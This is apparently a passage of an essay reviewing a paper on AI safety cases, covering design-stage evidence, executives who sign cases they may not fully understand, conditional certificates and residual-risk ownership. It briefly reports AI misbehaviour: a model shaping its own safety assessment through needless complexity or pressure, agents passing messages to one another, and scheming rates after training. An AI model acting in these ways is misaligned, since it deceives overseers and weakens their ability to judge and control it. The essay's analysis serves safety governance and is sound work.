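### Tests at the end or safety from the start

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also compares safety cases for AI with established practice in safety engineering. It mainly criticizes AI researchers for arguing mostly about whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its design, and they would not call it safe merely because it had not crashed in tests. A safety case for an AI model should likewise cover what the developer left out of the training data, why it chose one design over another, and how it will monitor the model after release.

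The paper finds a smaller fault in AISI's cyberattack template. The template gives evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A hospital reading such a case could not tell why the model's failure to solve a puzzle should be reassuring.

AI developers have a partial excuse for relying on late tests. An aircraft's designers specify what it should do, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they can't design out an ability they didn't expect. They can still choose what goes into the training data. A chief executive who knows only the final test results is missing evidence about Heron, some of which may be unfavourable.

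OpenAI has answered some of this criticism. Its September guidelines covered training, which earlier proposals had mostly neglected, and by November the company also required a safety review at each later stage. These reviews will be more useful if each considers what OpenAI learned at the previous stage. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another two months before the Hugging Face break-in, and a safety case that began with the finished model could easily have missed those messages.

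### An executive who cannot follow the case

Heron's full safety case might run to 400 pages and cover subjects as different as statistics and virology. Barrett and colleagues worry that someone could approve such a case without understanding it, especially when staff are in a hurry and AI systems write convincing documents. Heron might have helped write its own case, and the researchers warn that a model could influence its assessment by making the argument needlessly complicated or by creating pressure to accept it.

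Under one proposal, the person who makes the decision signs a "Personal Understanding Statement", which says that her understanding is sufficient for this decision. She has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why she faces this decision rather than another. For each of these, she should be able to reason through the main points, explain them in her own words, predict what would happen if something changed, raise objections, and say how the case would have to be revised. One suggested test is to have her defend the case without help from an AI system. Another is to give her a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system and see whether she finds the flaw.

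The executive doesn't have to understand every part of the argument herself. In her statement, she separates what she can defend herself from what she takes on trust, and she must explain why that trust is justified. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether her decision depends on it. In the dosing case, she may leave the statistics to a statistician, but she has to know that the argument fails if the pharmacists stop checking.

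The researchers tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, who played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team soon found that it could not support general use of the model across the company, so it limited the plan to writing product code and added further checks. The decision eventually changed from whether to use the model to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. When team members drafted their statements, they had to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case.

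The trial suggests that the method can change a decision, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The company was imaginary, the method's inventor supported the team, and nobody has run the tests of understanding on a decision-maker. The trial also does not show whether a signed statement can distinguish an executive who understands the case from one who has rehearsed the answers.

A chief executive may rely on her technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The trial also left open how she could show that this chain of trust is justified, a question that Barrett and colleagues raise but don't answer. If a particular doubt is passed on nine times out of ten at each of the three steps, it reaches her only about 73% of the time. She can shorten the chain by speaking to the engineers who wrote the weakest parts of the case and asking what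 they would have put in the summary.

An executive who cannot follow every page of the safety argument may therefore sign, as long as she understands what the conclusion depends on and says whose judgment she relied on for the rest. If she cannot name an event that would make her withdraw the certificate, she does not understand the argument well enough to sign. Before the Challenger launch, managers deferred too little to their engineers. An executive who goes against her experts needs to understand the subject far better than one who follows them.

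### "If these assumptions hold"

The lawyer now proposes a more cautious sentence: "If the hospitals' questions resemble those we tested, and a pharmacist checks every answer, fewer than one answer in 10,000 will lead to a wrong dose." This is easier to support because the chief executive no longer vouches for what the hospitals ask or whether pharmacists check the answers.

A conditional certificate is also easy to abuse. "If nobody misuses Heron, nobody will come to harm through its misuse" is true of every model. Nothing that happens when a certificate's condition isn't met can prove the certificate wrong. Suppose the chief executive knows that most of the hospitals have no pharmacist on duty at night. A wrong dose given at night in one of those hospitals couldn't refute her certificate, but a hospital that read it would assume that she expected pharmacists to check doses at night. As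 in *Omnicare*, she would mislead people by leaving out what she knew. She should therefore include only assumptions she has reason to believe, or state which ones she doubts.

A certificate that is conditional on assumptions can also hide most of the uncertainty. If the executive is 99% sure of the conclusion when the assumptions hold, and 90% sure that they will hold, the chance that the assumptions and the conclusion are both true is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. A certificate that gives only the 99% leaves out her 10% doubt about the assumptions.

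Each assumption needs someone who can check it. The hospitals can vouch for their pharmacists, and the developer can vouch that it has not changed the model. The developer may also be able to tell from its records whether the questions still resemble the 3,000 in the test. But nobody can vouch for an assumption like "no one will build a much better harness before August". The developer can only watch for such a harness and promise to withdraw the certificate if one appears.

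Makers of parts for cars and railways state the conditions under which a part is safe, and the buyer has to meet them. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, because RobotCorp could not reuse DeepMind's safety case for Gemini. DeepMind had assumed the oversight inside Google, which customers do not get when they buy the model. Its case also covered only severe harm, which the reviewers took to start at $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

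### Who accepts the remaining risk

Safety engineers give each residual risk an owner, who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. To decide, the owner has to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* mentions a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that the developer may be accepting the rest as residual risk. But that figure is only a rate, so a risk owner would also need to know what the model might do when it schemes and how many times it would scheme after release.

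British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works fairly well for a chemical plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would make the risk infinite. The paper suggests that the British principle eases this difficulty, but it is hard to see how. No cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss, so a company that took the principle literally could never stop making improvements.

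DeepMind has written that society, not the company, determines whether a harm counts as severe. The outside reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a definition, DeepMind has to say what its own case covers. OpenAI's leaders similarly argued in their December proposal that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Until a legislature or regulator makes these decisions, the companies will make them by default. At OpenAI, the people who accept the residual risk also run the business that benefits from the release.

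Researchers who take safety seriously can also end up with an arbitrary limit. RobotCorp's safety case had a target of one in 10,000, and the team recorded an open objection that nobody had worked out where the number came from.

The regulator has set the limit in the dosing case, but no public body has set one for nerve agents. The chief executive could still write honestly: "On the assumptions listed here, our experts put the chance that Heron helps someone make a nerve agent this year at between one in 1,000 and one in 50,000. I have decided to accept that risk. Nobody outside the company has approved it."
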